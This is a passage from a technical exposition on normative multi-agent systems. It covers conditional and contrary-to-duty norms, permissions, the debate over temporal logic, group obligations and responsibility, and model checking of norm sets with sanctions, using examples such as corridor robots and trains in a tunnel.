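Neither level settles which agent is responsible. In the framework of Alechina and colleagues, a conditional norm binds an agent, and the sanction falls on that agent. But the tuple doesn't name the agent, so the designer has to identify it through facts such as fineB. The sanctioned agent is not always the one that caused the violation. Suppose B must be past by the green flash, and neither robot may enter while the other is inside. If A drives in first and stays until the flash, B has to miss its deadline to obey the ban on entering. B is fined, though most people would blame A.

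### Duties that arise from a violation

The survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days. A customer who misses that deadline must pay with 5 per cent interest within 15 days, and one who misses the second deadline must pay with 10 per cent interest within a month. The two later requirements are contrary-to-duty norms, which come into force when someone breaks another norm. Such norms are common in legislation, and *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds several in the Act. Under Article 20, for example, a provider whose high-risk AI system does not conform to the Act must correct or withdraw it.

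Counting all days from the invoice, the first two duties become these conditional norms:

- Payment norm: (invoice, O(paid), day7, reminder)
- Interest norm: (day7 ∧ ¬paid, O(paidWithInterest), day15, collection)

They sort customers as follows:

| Customer | Payment norm | Interest norm |
|---|---|---|
| Pays on day 5 | complies | complies (never in force) |
| Pays with interest on day 12 | violates | complies |
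| Never pays | violates | violates |

The definition gives the right answer for each norm taken separately. It counts a norm that never came into force as complied with, which is useful because someone who pays on time should not be accused of failing to pay interest.

A single violation set divides behaviour into only two classes, so a designer who wants one verdict for the whole set of norms cannot distinguish all three customers. If breaking either norm is a violation, the customer who pays on day 12 gets the same verdict as the one who never pays. If only breaking both is a violation, the customer who pays on day 12 gets the same verdict as the one who pays promptly.

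Contrary-to-duty norms have been a problem for deontic logic since 1963, when Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements seem consistent and independent, but according to Pigozzi and van der Torre, translations into standard deontic logic turned out to be either contradictory or partly redundant.

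As with the dog and the sign, the example creates no paradox once each norm has its own violation set. Pigozzi and van der Torre add that making time explicit also removes the paradox "in a way". It does the same for the invoice, where the duty to pay interest begins only after the customer has missed the first payment date.

A violation can also create a duty for someone else. In one example, Smith ought not to rob Jones, but if he does, the authorities ought to punish him. If he robs Jones and they fail to punish him, the run contains two violations by different agents, and a single verdict on the whole run does not distinguish them.

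### Degrees of compliance

Gasparini and colleagues replace the single line with a ranking. The designer states which norms are more serious than others, and may leave some pairs unordered. One state is better than another if it complies with some norm that the other violates, and if every norm that it violates but the other complies with is less serious. A state gets rank 1 if no other state is better. Every other state ranks one place below the lowest-ranked state that is better than it. In the invoice example, the prompt payer ranks first, the late payer second and the one who never pays third, even if the designer has not compared the two norms.

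Their own example is a sea-guard patrol with a boat, a drone and a helicopter. The drone must monitor a restricted area, and if it doesn't, the helicopter must. If an unauthorised vessel enters, one of the three must intercept it, and if none does, one of them must send a report. The drone must also keep its location secret.

Suppose only the drone is close enough to intercept. Intercepting would break two norms, because the drone would stop monitoring the area and reveal its position. Staying put would break only the duty to intercept, so it would be the better choice if violations were simply counted. But if intercepting matters more than the other two duties, it is better under the ranking to send the drone and have the helicopter take over the monitoring. The designer can then use a model checker, a program that tests properties of a transition system, to check whether the patrol can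 always intercept or report without passing through a state above a chosen level of severity.

Gasparini and colleagues prefer a ranking to adding up penalties. If a robbery typically brings six months in prison and a murder 25 years, adding up the terms would make 50 robberies as bad as one murder. But in the Pac-Man study, Neufeld and colleagues point out that some risk of breaking the most important norm is often unavoidable. An agent that ranks this norm strictly above everything else will neglect every other norm, and its own task, to reduce that risk slightly. They therefore use penalties and adjust their size until the agent strikes an acceptable balance. A ranking is perhaps better for judging what agents have done, and penalties for guiding agents that are uncertain about the results of their actions.

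### Permissions and exceptions

Nobody can violate a permission. If A may enter the corridor, it does nothing wrong by entering or by staying out. A permission on its own therefore has an empty violation set, and it has an effect only when it removes something from another norm's violation set.

Logicians distinguish weak permission, which is the mere absence of a prohibition, from strong permission, which someone has granted explicitly. The definition of compliance provides weak permission automatically, since it covers everything that no norm forbids. Strong permissions usually serve as exceptions to prohibitions. Suppose A must stay out of the corridor while B has it reserved, except to tow B. The states that violate the norm are then those in which

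reserved ∧ inA ∧ ¬towing

is true. Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. If A must not tow B when B is carrying chemicals, the formula becomes

reserved ∧ inA ∧ ¬(towing ∧ ¬chemicals).

Such formulas soon become hard to read, and the designer has to revise them whenever an exception changes. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* keeps exceptions outside the norms, partly because agents may be reasoning about a norm when someone rewrites it. The Pac-Man study likewise gives each exception its own formula.

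The violation set doesn't distinguish weak permissions from strong ones, because both concern behaviour outside the set. They differ when someone adds a norm. Suppose the warehouse later bans A from the corridor at night. If A was free to wait there only because no norm forbade it, the ban removes that freedom without any conflict. The explicit permission to tow B does conflict with the ban, and someone has to decide which prevails. One principle, which Pigozzi and van der Torre take from Eugenio Bulygin, is that a lower authority cannot prohibit what a higher one has permitted.

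Broersen and colleagues also describe "dynamic" permissions, which protect agents from future prohibitions and which they compare to constitutional rights. Suppose the law explicitly permits all adults to vote and does not mention employment. Banning the unemployed from voting would stop unemployed adults from using their explicit permission, so the unemployed have a dynamic permission to vote. A violation set cannot express a dynamic permission, because such a permission restricts which norms a legislator may add, not what agents may do under the present ones.

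### The dispute over temporal logic

Governatori (2014) argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that LTL is unsuitable for real-life norms, using privacy rules that combine compensation and permission. The rules, based on Australian privacy law, forbid collecting personal information without a court order, and collecting medical information without permission to collect personal information. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it compensates for the illegal collection.

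Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds of information at once, then destroys the personal information unread, which makes up for collecting it. The company still never had permission to collect the personal information, so collecting the medical information was a violation. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed that it was a violation.

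To translate the rules into LTL, Governatori writes a prohibition of p as G ¬p. Deontic logic traditionally treats permission as the absence of a prohibition, and the negation of G ¬p is F p, which is why his formulas confuse "permitted" with "will eventually happen". One of his formulas for medical information is

G ¬personal → G ¬medical.

The formula is meant to express that if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information. It actually expresses that if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information. Once the company violates the ban on collecting personal information, the first part is false and the formula no longer restricts collecting medical information. The company's run satisfies all of Governatori's formulas, although the lawyers consider it illegal.

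Governatori anticipates the objection that F is a poor translation of "permitted", and agrees that it leads to odd results. He replies that F is the natural choice if permission is the absence of a prohibition, and that LTL seems to have no other way of representing permissions. Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, raise a similar objection to using temporal logic to check business processes.

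Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, answer that LTL does not need to represent permissions. It only needs to describe which runs comply. Their formulas, slightly simplified, sort the runs into three classes:

- **Fully compliant:** G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- **Compliant after compensation:** F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroyed) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
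- **Violating:** F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed)))

We can check that every run belongs to exactly one class. Suppose that at some point in the run, someone without an order collects medical information, or collects personal information that nobody destroys then or later. Then the formula for violating runs is true. The formula for full compliance is false because someone collected information without an order, and the formula for compensation is false because one of its last two parts fails.

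If neither of these things happens, the formula for violating runs is false and the last two parts of the compensation formula are true. The run is then compliant after compensation if someone collected personal information without an order, and fully compliant if nobody did.

The company in Governatori's example collects medical information without an order, so its run is a violation, as the lawyers thought. The proof also works for other kinds of compensation if the designer changes F destroyed in both places. For example, Alechina and colleagues suggest ¬read U destroyed, which requires that nobody read the information before someone destroys it. However, if the company illegally collects ten files and later destroys one, the fact "destroyed" becomes true and counts as compensation for all ten. The designer would need a separate fact for each file to prevent this.

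### What the reply leaves open

Governatori had partly foreseen this answer. He concedes that his example defeats one translation, not LTL itself, and that one could find all of a system's compliant paths and derive the norms from them. He considers this useless, because people have to do the legal reasoning first, and because a system will always pass a test derived from its own paths. The objection about testing does not apply to the three formulas, because they come from the rules rather than from a particular system, so a system can fail them.

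The complaint about legal reasoning is stronger. None of the formulas contains the rule that links medical information to the permission to collect personal information. Someone had to work out by hand that both depend on a court order. If the legislator makes consent a second ground for collecting personal information, the designer has to replace "order" with "order ∨ consent" in five places and notice that the change also affects medical information. In a defeasible logic, where a rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it, the designer would add one rule about consent, and the other changes would follow from it.

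Other logics of norms have difficulties here too. Governatori shows that his paradox also arises in standard deontic logic. He suspects that it affects any logic in which something is permitted if it happens in at least one legal state, because a state with a compensated violation still counts as legal. Input/output logic represents norms explicitly as pairs of a condition and a conclusion. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention the rule on medical information, whose condition and conclusion are both permissions, as a challenge for this logic.

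In their paper on safe reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues find that each side is right about a different claim. They prove that no LTL formula can represent an obligation the way a deontic logic operator does. Suppose such a formula were true on exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. Its negation would have to mean that the obligation does not exist, which is a permission. Since nobody can violate a permission, every run complies with it, so the negation would be true on every run. But at least one run complies with the obligation, and on that run the formula and its negation would both be true, which is impossible. The proof does not rule out formulas that only describe the compliant runs, such as G(q → p) for the obligation that p be true whenever q is.

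They also combine the two approaches. The designer writes the norms, with their exceptions and priorities, in a defeasible logic. A program then uses a theorem prover to check, for every combination of the basic facts, whether a state with those facts would violate a norm. The resulting LTL formula requires the agent to avoid all such states. This relieves people of much of the legal reasoning that Governatori had in mind, but it takes a lot of computation, since 20 facts already have more than a million combinations. The method also has trouble with contrary-to-duty norms. Once the agent has entered a forbidden state, the formula is false whatever the agent does next, so the agent can't use it to work out how to make amends.

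The Pac-Man study from 2026 gives every norm its own violation formula and penalty. An agent that breaks one norm therefore still has a reason to comply with the others, including any that the violation has just brought into force.

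## Writing norms for groups

Many norms concern what several agents do between them. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* mentions one in each style:

- State-based: no more than eight people may be in a lift at the same time.
- Action-based: no more than three schoolchildren may enter a shop together.
- Behaviour-based: two nurses must be on duty during a particular shift.

The designer forbids every state with nine or more people in the lift, whoever they are and however they got in. The shop norm forbids every transition in which four or more children enter, so thirty children can end up in the shop without a violation as long as no more than three enter at a time.

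The nurses' norm is less clear-cut. If it requires any two nurses at each moment, and the states record the shift and who is on duty, the designer can forbid the states in which fewer than two nurses are on duty during the shift. The norm has to be about runs only if the same two nurses must stay for the whole shift. Suppose nurses 1, 2 and 3 are on duty and nurse 1 goes home. This is fine if nurse 3 has been there since the shift began. If nurse 3 arrived halfway through, it is a violation, because only nurse 2 can now complete the whole shift. The step is the same in both cases, so the designer can't tell them apart without the history.

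### Each member or the group as a whole

A norm with a plural subject often doesn't specify whether it binds each member separately or the members together. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, compare two similarly worded rules. One requires programme committee members to return their reviews before the deadline, and every member has to do so. The other requires project team members to file a report within 48 hours of a meeting, and a single report is enough for the whole team to comply.

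The two readings can differ a great deal. For the corridor, they forbid these numbers of states:

| Norm | Binding each robot | Binding the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The robots must be past after six steps | 8 of the 9 possible states at step 6 | 4 (neither robot is past) |
| The robots must stay out of the corridor | 5 of the 9 states | 1 (both robots are in it) |

In the right-hand column, one robot getting past is enough to meet the obligation, and one robot staying out is enough to respect the prohibition. A designer who writes "the robots must" should therefore decide which column they mean.

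A norm that binds each member of a group is a set of individual norms, so it needs no new methods. A norm that binds the group as a whole is harder to handle because it may be impossible to divide among the members.

### Why a group ban may not split

Suppose both robots are waiting outside the corridor and each can go or wait. There are four joint actions, written with A's action first: (wait, wait), (wait, go), (go, wait) and (go, go). A group norm that forbids the robots from going at the same time rules out (go, go) and leaves the other three.

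Bans on individual actions cannot have the same effect. If they leave A with *a* actions and B with *b*, they permit *a* × *b* joint actions, because each of A's actions can be combined with each of B's. Both *a* and *b* are 1 or 2, so the product can be 1, 2 or 4, but not the 3 that remain when only (go, go) is forbidden. To rule out (go, go), the designer has to ban at least one robot from going, which leaves at most 1 × 2 = 2 joint actions. The rule that gives B priority bans A from going, so it also forbids the harmless (go, wait).

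A group norm splits into individual bans exactly when every mixture of two permitted joint actions is also permitted, where a mixture takes each agent's action from one or the other. Here (go, wait) and (wait, go) can be mixed to give (go, go), which is forbidden, so the norm does not split.

The loss grows with the size of the group. If ten children can each enter the shop or stay outside, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint actions. The norm against more than three entering together permits 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 of them. Individual bans can guarantee that limit only by keeping seven children out, because any four who are free to enter might do so at once. The other three can choose freely, which leaves 2³ = 8 joint actions.

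In return, the priority rule makes it clear who is responsible for a violation. If both robots go, A has broken its norm and B has not. Under the group norm, both took part in the violation and either could have prevented it by waiting, so there is no reason to fine one rather than the other. The group norm also doesn't settle who should go first, so two cautious robots can comply by waiting forever.

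But under the priority rule, A has to wait forever if B never moves, whereas the group norm would let A through. A compromise is a norm with memory that makes the robots take turns, banning A from going at one step and B at the next. This still leaves only two joint actions at any step, but A can go when its turn comes.

Splitting a group norm into individual norms is more attractive when no agent has a safe choice. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example by the philosopher John Horty in which two drivers approach each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or communicate. Each can swerve or continue. They collide if both swerve or both continue, so a group norm against colliding permits two of the four joint actions. Individual norms that prevent collisions can permit only one of these, for instance by requiring the first driver to swerve and the second to continue. Losing the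 other seems minor, because each driver then knows what to do, whereas under the group norm neither has an action that is sure to comply.

Suppose there is only the group norm, and both drivers continue and collide. The first driver might later say that he ought to have swerved, given what the other driver did. But when he chose, neither action was better than the other. Horty concludes that the driver may regret his choice but does not deserve blame for it.

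### Norms addressed to coalitions

A designer can also keep the group norm and state whom it binds. In *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, Knobbout and Dastani (2012) write a norm as a pair ⟨C, γ⟩. The coalition C can be any set of agents, and γ(a, q) is the set of actions that the norm discourages for member a in state q. The coalition breaks the norm when all its members take discouraged actions in the same step. An individual norm is the case in which C has one member.

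The ban on both robots going is a single norm of this form, with C = {A, B} and "go" as the discouraged action for each. The shop needs a norm for every group of four children, which makes 210 norms for ten children. If five enter together, they break five of these norms, and if six do, they break 15. If each broken norm carries a fine, the total penalty may rise faster than the designer intended.

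Since an agent can belong to several coalitions, there are several ways to obey or disobey. Knobbout and Dastani define seven types of behaviour for a coalition:

| Type | What happens at every step |
|---|---|
| Coalitional obedience | The coalition breaks no norm addressed to it or to any smaller group within it |
| Total individual obedience | No member breaks a norm addressed to that member alone |
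| Selective individual obedience | At least one member breaks none of the norms addressed to it alone |
| Neglectful obedience | Anything at all |
| Selective individual disobedience | At least one member breaks at least one of its own norms |
| Total individual disobedience | Every member breaks at least one of its own norms |
| Coalitional disobedience | The coalition and the smaller groups within it break every norm addressed to them |

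The disobedient types require agents to break a norm only in states where it applies. Each type of obedience implies the ones below it, down to neglectful obedience. Provided that every group member has its own norm, each type of disobedience also implies the ones above it.

Knobbout and Dastani illustrate the types with two trains at opposite ends of a tunnel that has room for one. Each train can wait or go, and they crash if both go at once. There are two norms. The pair must not both go, and train 2 must not wait while train 1 has yet to go through. At the start, the joint actions have these results:

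| | Train 2 waits | Train 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Train 1 waits** | Nothing changes; train 2 breaks its norm | Train 2 gets through; no violation |
| **Train 1 goes** | Train 1 gets through; train 2 breaks its norm | The trains crash; the pair breaks its norm |

Train 1 cannot ensure on its own that both trains get through safely. If it goes, train 2 may go too, and if it waits, train 2 may wait forever. But if train 2 obeys its norm, train 1 can wait one step and then go. If train 2 always disobeys, train 1 can go at once. Train 1 therefore needs train 2 to be predictable, whether it always obeys or always disobeys.

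Train 2 is in a worse position, which Knobbout and Dastani call a dilemma. If it obeys and goes, train 1 may go too, and they crash. If it disobeys and waits, it avoids a crash for now and keeps a safe passage possible later, but it may face the same choice at the next step.

The trains can also crash when each obeys every norm addressed to it individually, because train 2 complies by going and train 1 has no norm of its own. Only coalitional obedience rules out the crash. Coalitional disobedience is impossible here because no joint action breaks both norms.

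A designer could remove train 2's dilemma by also requiring train 1 to wait until train 2 has gone. If both trains then obey their own norms, they get through safely and the norm for the pair is redundant. This again trades freedom for clarity, because train 1 may no longer go first.

### Who controls the violation

Knobbout and Dastani use the states before and after a step to judge whether a coalition violated a norm. The coalition counts as violating the norm if its discouraged actions could have caused the step, even if its members did something else. Other agents can therefore sometimes cause an agent to violate a norm.

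Suppose A must not drive into the corridor, but B can push it in. The states before and after are the same as if A had driven in, so A is in violation although it tried to stay out. To identify such cases, Knobbout and Dastani ask whether a set of norms is self-supporting, meaning that the agents it binds control whether they break it. They distinguish three levels:

- **Weakly self-supporting:** no group of agents can force the others to break their norms.
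- **Strongly self-supporting:** every group always has some way to comply, whatever the others do.
- **Unconditionally self-supporting:** every group has at least one choice that its norms permit, and all such choices avoid a violation.

The level depends on what the robots can do. The first three rows of this table have the same structure as Knobbout and Dastani's own abstract examples:

| A's alternatives to driving in | B's options | Level of the norm |
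|---|---|---|
| Stay | Push A in, or leave it alone | Not self-supporting |
| Brace on the left, or brace on the right | Push from the left, or push from the right | Weakly |
| Stay, or lock its wheels | Push A in unless its wheels are locked, or leave it alone | Strongly |
| Stay | Nothing that can move A | Unconditionally |

In the second row, B cannot force a violation, because A can counter any push by bracing on the correct side. But the robots choose at the same time, so no choice guarantees that A complies. In the third row, A can always comply by locking its wheels. Staying is also permitted but leaves A at risk of a violation, so A needs to know more than its norms to be sure of complying.

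The designer can avoid the problem by forbidding the action of driving in instead of the step, but this works only if a monitor can distinguish driving in from being pushed in.

A group norm can pass these tests even when individual members cannot control whether it is met. If the norm against colliding binds Horty's two drivers as a pair, it is unconditionally self-supporting because every permitted combination of actions avoids a collision, but neither driver can avoid one alone. A designer who intends to punish individuals should therefore also check what each individual can do.

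### Who acts and who takes the blame

Aldewereld and colleagues separate three roles that the norms described so far have given to the same agents. Addressees are the agents the norm applies to, actors must do what it requires, and responsibles must make sure it is done and face the sanction if it isn't. For example, children under 16 must attend school, so they are both addressees and actors, but their parents are responsible. If a removal company has to subcontract the moving of a piano, the company is the addressee and the responsible party, and the subcontractor is the actor.

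Either task can fall to each member, to a representative or to the whole group. This gives nine combinations, which Aldewereld and colleagues illustrate with examples like these:

| | Individuals take the blame | A representative takes the blame | The group takes the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each member acts** | Reviewers return their reviews | Employees do a task for which management answers | Every child cleans a worktable, or the class misses its break |
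| **A representative acts** | The leader submits a report, or each student fails | A secretary takes minutes for which the chair answers | The child who broke a flowerpot confesses, or the class misses its break |
| **The group acts together** | No more than three children enter a shop together | PhD students pack their supervisor's things, or the supervisor takes the blame | The class cleans its room together, or misses its break |

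Whether each member acts separately or the group acts together affects coordination. Reviewers can work at any time before the deadline, but people lifting a table have to lift at the same moment.

Formally, a violation makes the atom viol(G, A, R, φ) true, where G stands for the addressees, A for the actors, R for the responsibles and φ for what the norm is about. A sanction rule can use this atom to determine whom to punish, which a plain violation atom would not allow. The actors must also bring about the result themselves or through agents over whom they have power. If a stranger cleans the classroom before the deadline, the children have still not met their obligation.

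Aldewereld and colleagues require a power relation in the cases that involve a representative. For example, a chair can answer for the minutes because the chair has power over the secretary. In *Organizational Structure and Responsibility* (2006), Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum had earlier used logic to study what such a relation means and what follows from it.

This condition is easy to write down but may not hold in practice. In the flowerpot example, the formal norm assumes that the class has power over the guilty child. If the other children don't know who broke the pot, or can't make that child confess, they lose their break for something they could not prevent. Collective blame seems easier to justify when the members can influence one another.

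### Dividing a group's duties

Another way to settle responsibility is to divide a group obligation into individual ones before anyone acts. Alechina, van der Hoek and Logan (2014), in *Fair allocation of group tasks according to social norms*, study how to do this while respecting a group's ideas of fairness. Their later paper, *Fair decomposition of group obligations*, extends the method to obligations that leave the order of tasks partly open, such as watering the plants twice a week, at least two days apart.

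In their main example, two flatmates have to do six chores in a week:

| Day | Chores |
|---|---|
| Monday | watering, groceries |
| Tuesday | dusting, vacuuming |
| Thursday | watering |
| Saturday | dusting |

Each flatmate can do one chore a day and states in advance what they are willing to do. The first offers to do the groceries and the watering as often as needed, and to dust and vacuum at most once each. The second offers either to do the groceries once and nothing else, or to dust once and water up to twice.

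If the second flatmate only does the groceries, the plan fails, because the first would have to dust and vacuum on the same day. With the other offer, the second has to water on Monday and dust on Tuesday, while the first does the groceries on Monday, vacuums on Tuesday and dusts on Saturday. Either of them can water on Thursday, so there are two possible allocations.

A fairness constraint can decide between the allocations. If nobody may do the same chore twice without the other doing it in between, the first flatmate has to water on Thursday. But this gives the first flatmate four chores and the second two, while the rejected allocation gives each three. Taking turns and sharing the work equally are different ideas of fairness, so the designer has to state which one matters.

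Repeating a plan can also change whether it is fair. Suppose a group has to do a task at every step, and no member may do it twice in a row. Any one-step plan becomes unfair as soon as the group repeats it, because the same member does the task every time. A two-step plan in which two members alternate is fair however often they repeat it.

Deciding whether any allocation fits the members' offers is NP-complete. It becomes easy if the order of tasks is fixed and everyone makes the same offer without alternatives. The designer then only has to check that there are enough members for the busiest step and that the members together have offered each task often enough.

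Successfully dividing an obligation among the group's members makes it much easier to tell who is to blame. The individual obligations must guarantee that the group obligation is met if everyone fulfils their own, so if the group fails, at least one member has failed too. But a member can fail without the group failing, for example if one flatmate forgets to water the plants and the other does it instead.

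When one agent's task depends on another's, the dependency affects who is to blame if the task isn't done. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a house that some agents build and another decorates. If the decorator's obligation is unconditional, the decorator violates it when the builders never build the house. It makes more sense for the obligation to apply only if the builders have finished. Grossi, Dignum, Royakkers and Meyer had used similar conditional obligations in 2004 to study who in a group should take the blame. Aldewereld and colleagues note that this 2004 approach covers only obligations and collective action, so it does not deal with group prohibitions such as the one for the shop.

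### What a group can bring about

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what agents are able to ensure. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ means that the group C has a strategy that makes γ true whatever the other agents do. A strategy determines the group's next actions after every history, and γ uses one of the temporal operators "next", "always" or "until". At the start of the corridor example:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬(inA ∧ inB) is true. A can prevent a meeting by never entering.
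- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (¬(inA ∧ inB) U pastA) is false. A cannot ensure that it gets past without meeting B, since B may enter at the same time or, if A lets it go first, never move.
- ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ (¬(inA ∧ inB) U pastA) is true. Together, the robots can ensure it.

Knobbout and Dastani extend this logic by adding types of obedience. Their formulas express that a coalition can ensure a result by obeying in one way if the other agents obey or disobey in another way. The results about the two trains are formulas of this kind, and a designer can use others to check whether a system still works when some members disobey.

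*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* suggests ATL for stating when a group violates its norms. A designer needs ATL, or something like it, when a violation depends on what the group could do. The lift, shop and nurse examples don't need it, because their violations depend only on what happens.

One such case is a norm against having too much power. Suppose one company owns robots A and B, a rival owns a third robot C, and all three use the corridor. The company must not be able to keep C out forever. A state violates this norm if

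⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ G ¬pastC

is true there. Watching the robots is not enough to detect the violation, since the company may never use its power. Given a model, though, the designer can work out in which states the formula is true and forbid those states.

ATL is also useful for a duty to prevent harm. Suppose a group must prevent a collision whenever it can. At a given point on a run, the group violates this norm if

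⟨⟨C⟩⟩ X ¬collision ∧ X collision

is true, where C is now the group. The formula means that a collision happens at the next step although the group could have prevented it. If this norm binds each of Horty's drivers separately, neither violates it when they collide, because neither could have ensured a safe outcome alone. If it binds them as a pair, they do violate it. In the corridor, either robot can prevent a meeting by waiting, so if both go, each violates the corresponding norm against meeting.

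However, a group can have a strategy without being able to agree on it. Horty's drivers have two ways to avoid a collision, but if each driver follows a different one, they collide. Blaming the pair would be harsh when they had no chance to communicate. *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions* (2017) examines when a plan coordinates the members of a group, and how publicly adopting it changes the situation in which each member decides. A rule that whoever is going downhill swerves would be enough to coordinate the drivers. It would also turn their shared obligation into two individual ones, so after a collision it would be clear which driver had broken the rule.

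## Checking a set of norms before the system runs

Before the system runs, a designer can test the norms on the transition system. The test should establish whether the agents can obey all the norms at once, whether they can break any of them, whether the system meets its objective with the norms in force, and whether it still does so if some agents disobey. A model checker can check all four, though some take much longer to check than others.

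### Can the agents obey all the norms together?

Norms are consistent with one another if at least one run complies with all of them. When the norms forbid states or transitions, the designer can test this by first deleting everything that any norm forbids. The designer then deletes every state that has no remaining outgoing transitions, along with the transitions into it, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The agents can obey all the norms if and only if the start state remains.

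Deletion is not enough to check liveness norms. Suppose again that A must not enter until B is past, B must not enter until A is past, and A must get past eventually. The two bans remove three of the four transitions from the start state and leave only the one in which both robots wait. The start state survives, but in the only remaining run both robots wait forever, so A never gets past. If the norms are LTL formulas for compliant runs, the designer can join them with "and" and use a model checker to test whether the result is false on every run. It is false on every run in this example, but for a consistent set the model checker would find a counterexample, a run that obeys every norm.

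*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar check by Esteva and colleagues for electronic institutions. Their norms prohibit or require actions after some condition occurs. To show that the norms are consistent, the designer has to find a possible record of the agents' interactions in which nobody does anything prohibited and no obligation is pending at the end. If the institution deals with only finitely many things, a theorem prover for propositional logic can do this.

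If the norms are inconsistent, the designer can look for a maximal consistent subset, which is a consistent set that would become inconsistent if any of the other norms were added. In the example, any two of the three norms form such a subset, so the designer still has to decide which norm matters least. Agents can face the same problem when they plan. N2APL, a language for programming agents that take norms into account, reduces it to scheduling plans that have durations and deadlines, which takes polynomial time under certain assumptions.

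Consistency is a weak guarantee because the one compliant run may depend on every agent's cooperation. Suppose B must be past the corridor after six steps and must not enter it until A is past. Both robots can comply if A sets off at once, but if A is still in the corridor after five steps, B has to break one of its norms. To rule this out, a designer can check whether B has a strategy for complying whatever A does. The designer can express this condition in ATL or in its extension ATL*, which allows any combination of temporal operators after ⟨⟨C⟩⟩.

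### Can the agents break any of the norms?

If a norm is a set of states or transitions, the model checker searches for a forbidden one that the system can reach. If the norm is a formula, the model checker tests whether every run complies. For the ban on both robots being in the corridor, it might return a counterexample in which both enter at the first step. The counterexample is often more useful than a yes-or-no answer, because the designer can judge whether that run should count as a violation.

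A norm that nobody can break is worth re-examining. It may be superfluous, like a ban on reversing for robots without a reverse gear, or it may contain a mistake, such as a prohibition whose deadline is always true. For a conditional norm, a separate check that the condition can become true is also useful. The prohibition triggered by the red lamp has an effect only if EF red is true, meaning that the lamp flashes red on at least one run.

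### How enforcement changes the model

To check whether the norms achieve their objective, the designer first works out how they change the system, a step Alechina and colleagues (2013) call a normative update. Its form depends on the style of the norms and on whether the designer regiments them or attaches sanctions to them.

Regimenting a state-based norm removes the forbidden states and every transition into or out of them. Regimenting an action-based norm removes only transitions. For the rule that the robots must not be in the corridor together, the two methods give slightly different models:

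| | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Original corridor | 9 | 25 |
| Without the state (in, in) | 8 | 18 |
| Without the four transitions into (in, in) | 9 | 21 |

The additional state in the last row makes no difference to the runs, since the robots can no longer reach it.

Conditional norms need a different method, because the same state can be a violation after one history and harmless after another. Alechina and colleagues therefore unfold the system into a tree whose nodes are histories. The corridor has 4 histories after one step, 16 after two and 49 after three, so the tree grows without end, but every state in it has only one past. The update then treats each violation in one of two ways:

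- If the norm has an ordinary sanction, the update adds the sanction to the facts that are true at the node where the violation happens.
- If the norm is regimented, the update cuts every branch that passes through that node.

Suppose the lamp flashes red and A drives in before the green flash. If the designer enforces the prohibition with a sanction, the node where A drives in now includes the fact fineA. If the designer uses regimentation instead, this removes all runs that begin with this history.

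Cutting branches can also remove histories that contain no violation yet. Suppose the lamp always flashes green five steps after red, and the designer regiments B's obligation to be past by then. If B is still outside the corridor four steps after the red flash, every continuation leads to a violation. The update cuts all of these continuations, which also removes the history they share.

### Objectives that survive and objectives that may not

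Regimentation only removes runs, so any property that holds on all runs of the original system also holds on all the runs that remain. If a property holds on only some runs, regimentation may remove exactly those runs.

Ågotnes and colleagues state this as a theorem about two parts of CTL. Universal formulas use only the quantifier A ("every run"), existential formulas use only E ("some run"), and in both, "not" may apply only to basic facts. Suppose K₁ has the same states as K₂ and some or all of its transitions, and every state in both systems has at least one outgoing transition. Then every universal formula true in K₂ is also true in K₁, and every existential formula true in K₁ is also true in K₂.

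In the original corridor, the universal formula AG(¬pastA ∨ AX pastA) is true, meaning that A never comes back once it is past. It is still true after the removal of (in, in), and the designer does not have to check it again. The existential formula

EX EX (pastA ∧ pastB)

means that both robots can get past in two steps. This is true in the original corridor, where they can enter together and leave together. Without (in, in), the fastest way takes three steps: B enters, then B leaves as A enters, and then A leaves. So a designer who needs both robots through in two steps has ruled this out by preventing them from meeting.

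The theorem does not cover objectives that mix the two quantifiers, such as AG EF(pastA ∧ pastB), which requires that a way out always remains open. That objective happens to remain true in the updated corridor. The corridor now also satisfies AG ¬(inA ∧ inB), which was false before, so the norm has achieved its purpose. But the corridor does not satisfy AF pastB, because the robots can still wait forever.

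### Objectives that count sanctions

Sanctions don't remove any of the system's possible runs, so an update that only adds fines doesn't change whether an objective about the robots' positions is true. To check whether the fines have any effect, the designer has to include them in the objective.

Alechina and colleagues extend CTL to CTLS for this purpose. Each E in CTLS has a multiset Z that bounds the sanctions and can contain the same sanction several times. E^≤Z φ means that φ is true on some run that starts in the current state and has sanctions that do not exceed Z. The designer can then check that good outcomes can be reached with little or no sanction and that bad ones cannot.

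Suppose A pays a fine if it enters before B is past:

(beforeA, P(inA), pastB, fineA).

Three formulas describe the effect on the corridor:

- E^≤0 F(pastA ∧ pastB) is true. Both robots can get past without a fine if B goes first.
- E^≤0 F(inA ∧ inB) is false. The robots cannot meet without a fine.
- E^≤{fineA} F(inA ∧ inB) is true. They can meet at the price of one fine.

The check shows what fine A would incur for a violation, but the designer has to judge whether one fine is enough to deter A. That depends on what A wants and what it can afford.

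To count fines, Alechina and colleagues translate these formulas into temporal logic without sanctions. From the start, A incurs the fine at least once on a run if

F(beforeA ∧ (¬pastB U (inA ∧ ¬pastB)))

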